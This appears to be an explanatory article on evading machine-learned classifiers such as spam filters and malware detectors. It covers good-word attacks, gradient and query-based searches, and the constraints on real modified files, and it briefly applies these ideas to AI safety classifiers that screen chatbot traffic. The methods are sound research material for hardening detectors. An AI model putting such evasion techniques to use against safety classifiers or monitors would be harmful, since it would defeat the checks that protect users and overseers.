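# Evasion of Learned Content Classifiers by Constrained Input Modifications

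## What is classifier evasion, and what limits the attacker?

Classifier evasion means changing an input so that a machine-learned classifier wrongly passes it as benign. The classifier may be a malware detector, a spam filter, or a program that checks a chatbot's traffic for dangerous requests. In each case, the attacker can edit the input before sending it, but the edited input must still serve its purpose, so malware still has to run and an advertisement still has to sell. Research on evasion has focused on images, where the attacker faces quite different constraints, and has studied malware much less.

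Similar questions arise for safety classifiers, which screen what a language model reads or writes for harmful content, and for provenance detectors, which judge whether an AI made a text or an image. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares several arrangements of safety classifiers: a pair with one for the user's message and one for the model's answer, a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, and a system whose first stage is a small probe of the language model's internal activity.

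### Features, scores and thresholds

A learned classifier is a function that a training algorithm fits to examples with known labels, which here are malicious and benign. The function works on numbers, so a feature mapping first converts each file or message into numbers, called features. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, attacked and then hardened Drebin, an Android malware detector with a simple feature mapping. Drebin extracts strings from an app, such as the permissions the app requests and the network addresses in its code. For every string on a long list, it then records a 1 if the app contains the string and a 0 if not.

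Researchers call the set of real inputs the problem space and the set of all possible feature lists the feature space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out these terms formally. The feature space includes lists that no real app produces, and an attacker can't use those lists because they have to send an app.

Drebin computes f(x) = w·x + b from the list x, where w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of the weights of the features present, and b is a constant. It reports malware if f(x) is zero or more. Equivalently, w·x is the app's score, and Drebin flags every app whose score reaches the threshold −b.

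For example, a toy detector for desktop programs has five yes/no features and flags any program that scores 2 or more.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Deletes backups | +3 |
| Writes a start-up entry | +2 |
| Is packed (its code is compressed or hidden) | +1 |
| Imports a printing library | −2 |
| Has a help file | −3 |

Ransomware that deletes backups and writes a start-up entry scores 3 + 2 = 5, and the detector flags it. Printing functions and help files have negative weights because most of the training programs that had them were legitimate. These weights help prevent false alarms. A legitimate backup manager might delete old backups, start with the computer, print reports and come with a manual. It scores 3 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 0 and correctly passes. But if the ransomware's author adds a printing library and a help file, the ransomware has the same five feature values as the backup manager,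 so it passes too. Either addition alone would leave the score too high to pass, at 3 with the library or 2 with the help file.

Two rates measure a classifier's performance. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold can reduce false positives, but it can also reduce detections. For example, the toy detector gives a packed computer game that writes a start-up entry a score of 3 and wrongly flags it. Raising the threshold to 4 would let the game through and still catch the unmodified ransomware, which scores 5, but it would miss a malicious program whose only listed feature is that it deletes backups.

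Operators of large services watch the false positive rate closely, since most of their traffic is benign. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a safety classifier raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Some systems use two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a first classifier handles the clear cases, and only inputs that score between the two thresholds go to a language model that uses more compute.

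### What the attacker can touch, and what the attacker knows

Evasion happens after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. An attacker could poison the toy detector by adding mislabelled programs to its training set until the weight for deleting backups shrank. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the program and leaves the weights as they are.

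A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and usually its training data. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, which may be a score or just a yes or no. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between grey-box, such as when an attacker knows how the features work but not what the model learned from them. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Demontis and colleagues test it because it gives an upper bound on the damage. A detector that withstands a good white-box attack should also withstand attackers who know less.

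### Good words

Spam filtering was an early case of classifier evasion. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that nearly all data mining at the time assumed that data did not change in response to the classifier. But spammers constantly adapted to filters by inserting "non-spam" words and breaking up telltale ones with stray punctuation, and they found new tricks once the filters caught up. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which both sides have costs. The spammer's costs limit the edits, because a message changed too much no longer helps to sell the product.

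In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how far one of these tricks could go. They trained two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights and compare the sum with a threshold, just as the toy detector does. In naive Bayes the weight of a word is

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

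so a word that turns up more often in legitimate mail has a negative weight. Lowd and Meek called these "good words". A spammer who appends enough of them sinks the score without touching the advertisement.

To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek set both to a false positive rate of 10% and rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any set of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. They tried three ways of guessing good words without access to the filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already padding their mail with random words. The most frequent English words worked, but with most sources of word counts, the attack needed more than a thousand of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam did much better. With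 the best source for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. An attacker who could send test messages needed far fewer.

A false positive rate of 10% is high for a mail filter, and Lowd and Meek attribute it partly to users' labelling mistakes. The filters were more vulnerable at a stricter setting of 5%. Without any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but this accuracy did not make it safer. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so that one feature covers most of the distance for the median message. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can find the features with large negative weights, which is hard by guessing and easier with test messages.

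### Small changes and working changes

The best-known evasion attacks are on images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a picture by shifting its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. Each shift moves the score very little, but the attacker picks the direction of each one so that the effects add up across the image's many pixels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the general case, in which two pictures can look identical to the human eye but get different answers from the network. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to such changes a "toy" problem and consider it largely unsolved after a decade of work.

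Researchers limit the size of the change to an image as a proxy for keeping its content the same. As Rando and colleagues note, replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an interesting attack. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the limit is ‖δ‖ ≤ δ_max. A typical limit lets no pixel value change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Software needs different rules, because a small change can make a program invalid or useless to the attacker, while a large one may do neither. The conditions that a modified input must meet to stay valid and useful are its feasibility constraints. In feature space, Pierazzi and colleagues express some of these constraints as a lower and an upper bound on the change to each feature, δ_lb ≤ δ ≤ δ_ub, with no limit on the total change. The lower bound is zero for any feature that the program needs.

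How robust a detector looks depends on which changes the researcher lets the attacker make. If the ransomware's author may add or remove only one of the toy detector's features, no change brings the score below 2, so the detector looks robust. But the author has no reason to stop at one change. If the rule instead allows any number of additions, the ransomware can reach eight feature lists, counting the original, and two of them pass the detector.

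Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to a large body of work on defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They classified attackers by what they allow them to submit. The most restricted attacker is given a randomly chosen example and may change it only in ways that no human could detect, while the least restricted may submit anything. Spammers and malware authors fall in between, since they can build any input they like, even from scratch, as long as it delivers its payload. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would have to keep the change undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for instance, has to fool the copyright detector but can crop the video noticeably, because viewers will tolerate it.

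The little that is known about real attackers fits this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

Some malware researchers still limit the size of the modification. Demontis and colleagues cap the number of features the attacker changes, arguing that heavy manipulation leaves traces and that many changes at once may break the app. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would restrict themselves this way. The risks are real, but a count of features measures them badly because it treats a spare help file the same as a rewritten core routine.

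Safety classifiers differ even more from the image setting. A harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers almost always place no limits on the attacker's input. Someone who wants to pass off AI-written text as human work is more constrained, because the altered text must keep the intended meaning.

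### Why attackers mostly add

An attacker can set any pixel of an image to any value and still have an image. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, contrast this with an executable file, where changing an arbitrary byte will most likely alter what the program does or stop it from running. However, a Windows program may contain sections that it never uses, which give an attacker room to add content that a detector reads if it processes the whole file. Fleshman and colleagues compare these sections to pixels that remain in an image file but are cropped out of view. An attack that only adds content is called an additive attack, and the good-word attack is an early example.

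Demontis and colleagues consider both adding and removing features in Android apps. Adding a permission to the manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs, doesn't affect what the app already does, and neither does adding code that never runs. Removing features is much harder. An app that loses a permission it relies on also loses the function that needs it. The app's author can encrypt a network address to hide it, but the code that decrypts it may add suspicious features of its own. Android also closes a running app that passes the wrong type of data to a function, so a careless deletion can stop the app. Similarly, if the toy ransomware no longer deletes backups, it scores 2, which the detector still flags, and its victims can restore their files.

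Attackers are also limited in what they can add. A detector that examines only the code an app can reach will ignore dead code, so the attacker has to add to live code without breaking it. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that injecting a large number of features may not always be feasible.

Even so, malware researchers commonly study additive attacks. Fleshman and colleagues cite a survey in which nine out of ten works on evading detectors of malicious PDF files used only additions. They suggest that attackers have no reason to try a harder attack while an easier one works. The survey covers research papers rather than real attacks, however, and malware authors also have other methods, such as packing a whole program to obscure its contents, which Fleshman and colleagues set aside.

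Current malware detectors still have the weakness that Lowd and Meek measured in spam filters. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that linear detectors, and the common neural networks that work on yes/no features, begin by summing a contribution from every feature present. Adding benign features can therefore cancel malicious evidence that is still in the file. Monotone classifiers, whose score never falls when a feature value rises, are meant to prevent this.

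## How does an attacker compute an evading feature vector?

Researchers also call a feature list a feature vector. An attacker who knows the classifier can look for an evading vector by solving an optimisation problem. Let x be the vector of the original malicious input, δ the list of changes to it, and f the classifier's score minus its threshold. The attacker then has to

minimise f(x + δ) subject to δ ∈ Δ(x),

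where Δ(x) is the set of changes that the attacker can make and afford. The changed input evades the classifier if f(x + δ) is below zero. In an additive attack on yes/no features, the attacker may only switch features on, so δ_j is 0 or 1 for each absent feature and 0 for every feature already present.

The toy detector's threshold is 2 and the ransomware scores 5, so f starts at 3. The attacker can add any of three absent features. The attacker leaves out packing the program, which would raise the score, and adds the help file and the printing library, which together lower it to 0. The attacker can find these two just by sorting the absent features by weight. Each feature in a linear classifier contributes the same amount regardless of which others are present, so adding features in order from the most negative weight gives the lowest possible score for any given number of additions.

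In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues have the attacker push the score as low as the limits allow. They point out that if the attacker stopped as soon as the score dropped below the threshold, an operator could defeat the attack by adjusting the threshold slightly. The disguised ransomware, with a score of 0, would still pass if the operator lowered the threshold to 1.

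Sorting by weight stops working once some changes cost more than others. Suppose a spammer has to lower a score by at least 4 and can add either or both of two phrases. One lowers the score by 3 at a cost of 2, and the other lowers it by 4 at a cost of 3. The first gives a larger reduction per unit of cost, but it isn't enough alone, and using both costs 5, while the second alone costs 3. Dalvi and colleagues wrote this problem as an integer program that minimises the total cost of the changes needed to close the gap between the message's score and the threshold. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But if the attacker rounds the weights to whole numbers, dynamic programming can find the lowest-cost way to reach each possible reduction by considering one feature at a time. In Dalvi and colleagues' tests on email, this took about half a second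 per message when longer words cost more, and under 5 milliseconds when all words cost the same.

### Following the gradient

In a neural network the effect of one feature depends on the others, so no fixed ranking of features exists. The attacker can use the gradient ∇f(x) instead, which lists how steeply the score rises with each feature at the point x. The attack by Biggio and colleagues takes a small step against the gradient, recomputes it at the new point and repeats:

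x_new = x_old − t ∇f(x_old),

where the algorithm scales the gradient to length 1 and t sets the length of the step. If a step goes too far from the original input, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when the score no longer falls.

This search can get stuck at a point where every small step raises the score but the classifier still flags the input. It can also wander into regions that contain no training data. The score means little there, and an attacker who is working from an approximate copy of the model has no reason to trust it. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards closeness to benign examples, and minimise

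F(x) = f(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − x_i)/h).

The sum runs over n benign examples x_i. The function k is largest when x equals x_i and shrinks with distance, at a rate controlled by h. The parameter λ sets the weight of closeness relative to the score. Biggio and colleagues show the effect of λ by changing a handwritten 3 until a classifier labels it a 7. The result barely resembles a 7 when λ is 0 and looks like a blend of the two digits when λ is 10.

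They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that count about 100 keywords describing the objects in a file. The attack could only raise the counts, because adding an object to a file is easy but removing one can corrupt it. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a linear detector missed almost all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. The gradient of a linear detector is its list of weights, which is the same at every point, so the search kept raising one keyword's count until that count reached a cap.

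Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, in large part because the search was weak. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between malicious and benign, so the gradient there was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. The extra term gave the search a direction to follow in these flat regions, and evasion rose markedly. Against the linear detector, where the gradient alone already pointed the right way, the term only slowed the attack. The experiment was small, with 1,000 files, but the same problem applies whenever robustness is measured by whether an attack fails.

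### Switching on yes/no features

A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted gradient search to such yes/no features in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. Their neural networks take Drebin's features as input and output the probability F_0 that the app is benign and the probability F_1 = 1 − F_0 that it is malicious. In each round, the attack computes the slope ∂F_0/∂x_j for every absent feature x_j that it may add, then adds the one with the largest slope. It recomputes the slopes every round because each addition may change them. The attack stops when the app is classified as benign, when it has added 20 features, or when no remaining feature has a positive slope.

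The method is greedy, meaning it takes the most promising step each time and never undoes one. It finds the best answer on the toy detector, adding the help file and then the printing library, but on a neural network it can miss an evasion that needs a combination of features. Suppose the toy detector subtracted nothing for a printing library or a help file alone and 4 for both together. A small network could compute this as −4·max(0, x_print + x_help − 1). For the original ransomware, the slopes for both features are zero, so the greedy search stops, although adding both would lower the score to 1 and evade detection.

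Even so, the greedy search worked well on Android malware. Grosse and colleagues used the Drebin data set, which has 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and 545,333 features. They let the attack add features only to the manifest, where each addition takes one extra line. They trained networks with many architectures. Depending on the network, 35% to 84% of the malicious apps it had originally detected evaded it after the attack, and the average number of added features ranged from 10.5 to 17.8.

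These are few changes compared with half a million possible features, but the average malicious app in the data set has only 62 features, so the attack lengthened a typical app's feature list by roughly 17% to 29%. Grosse and colleagues chose the limit of 20 to keep an average app's feature count within the usual range.

Their main design, with two layers of 200 neurons, did no better than most. Between 63% and 78% of previously detected malware evaded it, depending on the share of malware in its training batches. They also trained this design on manifest features alone, the only kind the attack could add. In the worst case, 99% of the malware then evaded it. An additive attack therefore does less damage when more of the evidence lies in features that an attacker can't easily change.

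### Attacking without the model

An attacker who can't see the model can train a substitute, run the gradient search on it, and hope the result also evades the real classifier. Biggio and colleagues tested this on their PDF detectors. Their attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but not the training data or the weights. The attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as in the detector's training set, labeled them with the detector, and trained a substitute on those labels. Attacks computed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than attacks computed on the real model.

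Substitutes also help against decision trees and random forests, whose scores change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient to search with. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) notes that the attacker can train a smooth substitute for such a model and run the gradient search on that instead.

The attacker's other option is to search using only queries. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a low-cost evasion. Their attacker can submit any feature vector, sees only whether the classifier flags it, and starts with one flagged example and one that passes. The cost of an evasion is Σ a_j |δ_j|, where δ_j is the change to feature j and a_j is the cost of changing that feature by one unit.

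If the classifier is linear and the features take continuous values, the attacker can measure the weights. The attacker starts with one example that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and changes the features of the first to match the second, one at a time, until the answer flips. The feature that flips it must have a nonzero weight, and a binary search on that feature's value finds a point very close to the threshold. From there, the attacker works out the weight of each other feature by finding how far it has to move to flip the answer. The attacker then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing any other would cost more for the same reduction in the classifier's score. The resulting evasion costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε above zero that the attacker chooses, and the number of queries is polynomial in the size of the problem.

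Yes/no features don't allow such fine measurements. Lowd and Meek proved that it is NP-complete even to determine whether a given feature can ever affect a linear classifier's answer. But an attacker doesn't need to know this for every feature. If all changes count equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from the passing example and repeatedly tries to undo one of its differences from the original malicious input, or to replace two differences with one. It keeps each change if the result still passes.

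On the toy detector, the passing example might be a document viewer whose only features on the list are a printing library and a help file. It scores −5 and differs from the ransomware in four features. The attacker first restores the deletion of backups, which raises the score to −2, and then the start-up entry, which raises it to 0. Both versions pass. Removing the printing library would then raise the score to 2, and removing the help file instead would raise it to 3. The detector would flag either version, so both features stay. No other single change can replace both. The attacker ends up with the same two additions as before, without having seen a weight or a score.

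Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this search on their two spam filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the search failed because it never found a first feature that flipped the filter's answer. The figures that follow cover only the successful runs. More than half of these changed at most 17% more words than the optimum, and none changed over 50% more. With a list of 1,000 random words, the median run against the maximum entropy filter took 9,000 queries and changed 12 words. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run against naive Bayes took 261,000 queries, and the longest took 6.5 million. Naive Bayes was harder to evade because fewer of its weights were large, and some defences spread the weight evenly for this reason.

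*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory beyond linear classifiers. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it flags or the inputs it passes form a convex region. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing, and so are anomaly detectors that pass everything within a certain distance of a central point.

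Suppose first that the flagged region is convex. The inputs that the attacker can reach at a total cost of C or less form a diamond around the original. It has two corners for each feature, one reached by only raising that feature and one by only lowering it, each at cost C. If the classifier flags every corner, convexity means that it also flags everything in between, so evasion must cost more than C. If any corner passes, that corner is an evasion at cost C. A binary search on C then approximates the lowest-cost evasion. With D features and L steps of binary search, the best version of this method needs on the order of L + √L·D queries. Any method needs at least as many queries as the larger of D and L to guarantee success.

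If the passing region is the convex one, testing the corners isn't enough, because the region may touch the diamond somewhere between them. Nelson and colleagues use random sampling for this case, and the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵. For 100 features that is about ten billion queries, so an attack with a polynomial bound can still be impractical.

Neither method reconstructs the classifier's boundary, and doing so can take exponentially many queries when the region is a general convex shape. A model may therefore be easy to evade even if it is hard to copy. However, both results assume that the classifier stays fixed and that the attacker can test any feature vector. An attacker who has to build a real file or message for each query can't test most feature vectors.

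### When the operator responds

The operator of a classifier can also anticipate the attack. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer gains a fixed amount of utility for each spam message that passes and loses some for every change, so the spammer benefits from altering a message only if the changes needed to evade the filter lose less than the gain. The operator gains utility from correct decisions, loses it through mistakes, and may also lose some by measuring certain features. Each side knows the other's losses. The spammer moves first, using the integer program to find the evasion of an ordinary naive Bayes filter that loses the least utility, and the operator replies with a filter that takes this move into account.

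The reply changes one ingredient of naive Bayes, the probability of seeing a given message if it is spam. Let A(x) be the message that the spammer sends in place of x. The new filter uses

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x with A(x) = x′.

In the toy example, a program with every listed feature except packing could be either the backup manager or the disguised ransomware. An ordinary filter uses only how often unmodified malware has those features. The adjusted filter also counts malware that starts without the printing library and the help file, because its author would add both.

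Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. The adjusted filter missed 93 and produced no false positives, while the ordinary one produced two. It produced fewer because spammers in this model rarely send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be legitimate. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adjusted one missed 164.

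This test favored the adjusted filter because the spammer made exactly the move that the operator had assumed. Dalvi and colleagues also simulated a longer contest, in which the spammer adapted to each new filter and the operator adapted in turn. The adjusted filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium. Words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the next filter no longer treated them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, they became rare in spam, and the following filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again.

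### Features that depend on each other

Most of these searches treat features as if the attacker could set each one separately, but many features constrain each other. A phishing detector might record the percentage of links on a web page that are empty and the percentage that lead to other sites. A gradient search could set the first to 100% and the second to 20%, which no real page can match, because an empty link leads nowhere. It could also set a yes/no feature to an impossible value such as 0.5.

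*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) builds these dependencies into an attack on neural networks that classify tabular data. It first learns rules from a sample of real data. Each rule lists conditions that can't all hold at once. In a bank's marketing records, for instance, a client the bank didn't contact in the previous campaign can't have a known outcome for that campaign. CaFA then runs a gradient search that scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole-number features, and keeps every category valid. One version repeats the search, each time freezing the feature that contributes least, so that few features change. Finally, a constraint solver adjusts the result until it satisfies the learned rules.

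On a data set of phishing pages, Ben-Tov and colleagues counted the attacks that fooled the classifier and obeyed a set of learned rules. Without access to those rules, ordinary gradient search succeeded on 3.3% of pages and CaFA on 77.7%. Most of the gap comes from CaFA respecting the type and range of each feature and changing few of them. When both attacks could use the rules, the figures rose to 67.1% and 87.6%.

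A researcher who ignores dependencies and counts impossible vectors as evasions can therefore make a classifier look much weaker than it is. Researchers can also overestimate a classifier's robustness by using a weak attack. An earlier group reached at most 60% on the same task and concluded that such constraints protect a classifier, but CaFA's higher rate suggests that much of this apparent protection was due to the group's weaker attack.

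The learned rules are imperfect, so an attack that satisfies all of them may still be impossible to carry out. Ben-Tov and colleagues broke known dependencies in genuine bank records and tested whether the rules rejected the altered records. Rules from the method behind the phishing figures rejected only 7.9% of them. CaFA's preferred rules rejected 75.1%, but they also rejected about 12% of genuine records.

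Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to edit 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the vectors that the attack had computed. With the best versions of the attack, they succeeded for about 55% of the pages without changing how the pages looked. Adding CaFA's preferred rules gave no improvement over just changing as few features as possible. The rules captured coarse dependencies, such as a web address having no more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between different kinds of links. When the solver adjusted a vector to fit the rules, it sometimes broke one of these subtler dependencies.

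## When can a feature-space attack be carried out on a working file?

An attacker who has computed an evading feature vector still needs a file that produces it. The feature mapping φ takes a file z to its feature vector φ(z). The attacker starts with a malicious file z whose vector is x and computes a change δ that makes f(x + δ) negative. Finding a file z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Ben-Tov and colleagues solved it by hand for only about half of their phishing pages.

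Some feature vectors correspond to no possible file, such as one describing a phishing page whose links are all empty even though some lead to other sites. *Tarallo* (2025), which presents an attack on detectors that monitor a program's behaviour, notes that feature mappings for programs are generally not surjective.

Other vectors each correspond to many files, because the mapping discards most of a file's contents. The disguised ransomware has the same vector as the backup manager, so an attacker who searched for any program with that vector might find a legitimate backup tool.

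The mapping usually has no gradient either. An image classifier's internal features can't be converted back into pixels exactly, but its calculation has a gradient all the way back to the pixels, so the attacker can follow that gradient to change the pixels directly. Drebin's yes/no feature for a permission has no gradient with respect to the app's bytes. *REPLICANT* (2026), a work on training policies for evading and hardening malware detectors, points out that the attacker has to add the permission itself to the app to change that feature from 0 to 1.

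### Four constraints on the modified file

Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define the attack as a search over edits to the file. If T is a sequence of edits and T(z) is the file it produces, the attacker has to

minimise f(φ(T(z)))

while meeting four constraints. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) kept this framework in an extended journal version of the paper.

*Available transformations* are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. In one attack on Windows malware detectors, the attacker could only add API calls (requests to the operating system) that had valid parameters and did nothing. An attacker can change any pixel in an image as long as its value remains a whole number from 0 to 255. This constraint depends on the attacker's tools, so it loosens as the tools improve.

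*Preserved semantics* means that the modified file still does what the original did. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests that the two files must pass. A typical test for programs is to run both versions on the same input and check that their outputs match. Researchers who attacked detectors of malicious PDF files opened each modified file in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and checked that its malicious network activity still occurred.

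A constraint defined by tests is only as strict as those tests. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) object in *DroidBreaker* that earlier researchers often checked only whether a modified Android app installed and ran without crashing. Malicious code often runs as a background service, which such a check may never trigger.

*Plausibility* means that a person who inspects the file would take it for a genuine one. Researchers who disguised the authorship of source code surveyed developers on whether the result looked suspicious. Others, who fooled face recognition with printed glasses frames, required smooth colour transitions so the frames would look legitimate.

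Malware often doesn't face this kind of inspection. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that the victim never looks at a program's bytes. Plausibility matters more if an analyst reviews the file or the victim has to look at it, as with a phishing page.

*Robustness to preprocessing* means the attack survives any automatic cleaning before classification. An operator might strip out code that never runs, or compress an image to remove faint pixel patterns. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise the attack by Grosse and colleagues because it adds manifest entries for permissions the app never uses, which an operator can easily find and remove. Cortellazzi and colleagues call this constraint "absent artifacts".

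Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A that the attacker expects. Exact equality is stricter than necessary. Compression slightly alters almost any photograph, but the attack still works if the compressed version evades the classifier.

Pierazzi and colleagues write Γ for the four constraints together and Ω for the limits they imply in feature space, such as the lower and upper bounds on δ. Ω is looser than Γ because some requirements have no counterpart among the features. For example, an attacker may want the program to stay about as large as a typical benign one, but the detector may not measure size. A feature change can therefore satisfy Ω even if no file that satisfies Γ produces it.

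### Side-effect features

An edit that keeps the file working often changes more features than the attacker intended. To add an API call, the attacker may also have to supply parameters and import the code that the call depends on, and the detector may have features for those too. Features that change only because the file has to remain valid are side-effect features. If η is the list of these changes, the modified file has the vector

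φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

In a linear detector, side effects change the score by w·η. The attacker didn't choose the affected features for their weights, so the score can rise or fall.

Suppose the ransomware author's only tool for adding a help file also compresses the program, so that the program counts as packed. The feature-space search predicted a score of 0, but the real file scores 3 + 2 + 1 − 2 − 3 = 1. It still passes because the threshold is 2, but the margin has halved. A side effect that added 2 would have made the attack fail. Such side effects give attackers a second reason to push the score as low as possible, besides the chance that the operator will adjust the threshold.

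Pierazzi and colleagues compare side effects to projection in numerical optimisation. Many algorithms, including the gradient attack by Biggio and colleagues, take a step that may leave the permitted region and then move back to a permitted point. Similarly, the attacker first computes δ*, the best change that Ω allows, which gives the vector x + δ*. If no working file has that vector, the attacker has to accept a nearby one that some working file does have, and η is the difference between the two. In the toy example, x + δ* represents the unpacked program with a printing library and a help file, and η switches on "is packed".

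The margin tends to shrink because every working file that satisfies Γ has a vector that Ω allows, so if δ* gives the lowest score within Ω, no working file can score lower. The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who stops as soon as the score falls below the threshold, because that attacker hasn't reached the lowest score and side effects may lower the score as easily as raise it.

The comparison is also loose because an ordinary projection algorithm uses a formula for the permitted region, and nobody has one for the set of feature vectors that working apps produce. That set may consist of several separate pieces. In general, the attacker has to make the edit and extract the features again to find out what vector it produces. The same addition can also have different side effects in different programs.

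### A necessary condition and a sufficient one

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when a feature-space attack carries over to real files. The first is that an attack on a working file can succeed only if a feature-space attack exists, that is, only if

f(x + δ) < 0 for some δ that satisfies Ω.

Suppose T(z) satisfies all four constraints and evades the classifier, and let δ† = φ(T(z)) − x be the resulting change in features. Since T(z) satisfies Γ, δ† satisfies the looser limits Ω. The score of x + δ† is negative because T(z) evades the classifier. So δ† is a feature-space attack.

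Defenders who can prove that no vector permitted by Ω evades the classifier don't need to examine any files. But Ω has to permit everything the attacker can do. A limit of one change per program, for instance, would leave out attacks that make several changes.

The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. A feature-space attack must exist, and the attacker must also be able to realise every change that Ω allows. In symbols, for every δ that satisfies Ω there must be a sequence of edits T such that

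T(z) satisfies Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

In the proof, the attacker has a separate edit for each feature that can set it to any value without changing the others. The attacker picks a feature change δ that evades the classifier, then builds the file by applying these edits one after another, with no side effects.

Images come close to this ideal, since an attacker can set each pixel independently. Software rarely does, because many features depend on the same code. For instance, adding a screen to an Android app may require adding a class and the other classes it refers to, which contain their own API calls. Some features can't change separately even in principle. Gimenez and colleagues discuss detectors that record each byte value's share of the bytes in a program's readable text. These shares sum to 1, so raising one lowers others.

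The condition is also stricter than necessary, because an attacker needs only one evading vector that they can realise. In the toy example, no available edit adds a help file without also packing the program, so the condition fails, but the ransomware still gets past the classifier with a score of 1. So an operator can't conclude that a classifier is safe just because the available edits have side effects.

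An attacker also cannot rely on a feature-space attack alone. Suppose the operator lowers the toy detector's threshold to 1. An evading vector with a score of 0 still exists, but the best version the attacker can build scores 1, so the detector flags it. The backup manager scores 0 and still passes. The attacker calculated a vector that matched the backup manager's, but the side effect gives the program actually built a different vector, which makes the two programs distinguishable.

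An attacker who can change some features without side effects may search only among those. The attacker can then produce a working file for any evading vector the search finds. Grosse and colleagues did something similar by adding features only to the manifest. But the restriction can exclude attacks that would have succeeded. For example, if the toy ransomware's author adds only the printing library, because that edit has no side effects, the score stays at 3.

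### Searching over edits

An attacker who can't make every feature change in a working file has to search among possible edits to the file instead. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main search strategies, which some attacks combine.

A problem-driven search starts from the file, makes random edits, and uses the resulting scores to choose which edits to try next. One attack on PDF detectors used genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates a population of files and keeps the most promising. The attack on source-code authorship used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of edits and spends more time on those that have worked well so far. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals, and every score already includes the side effects because it comes from a real file. However, each trial requires a new file and a query, and many edits may not affect the classifier's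 output at all.

A gradient-driven search starts from the features that would lower the score most and looks for edits that produce them. The attacker needs an approximate inverse of the feature mapping, essentially a catalogue of edits and how each is expected to change the features. Pierazzi and colleagues used this strategy to attack Android apps. They considered it generally infeasible to calculate the exact impact of side effects in advance.

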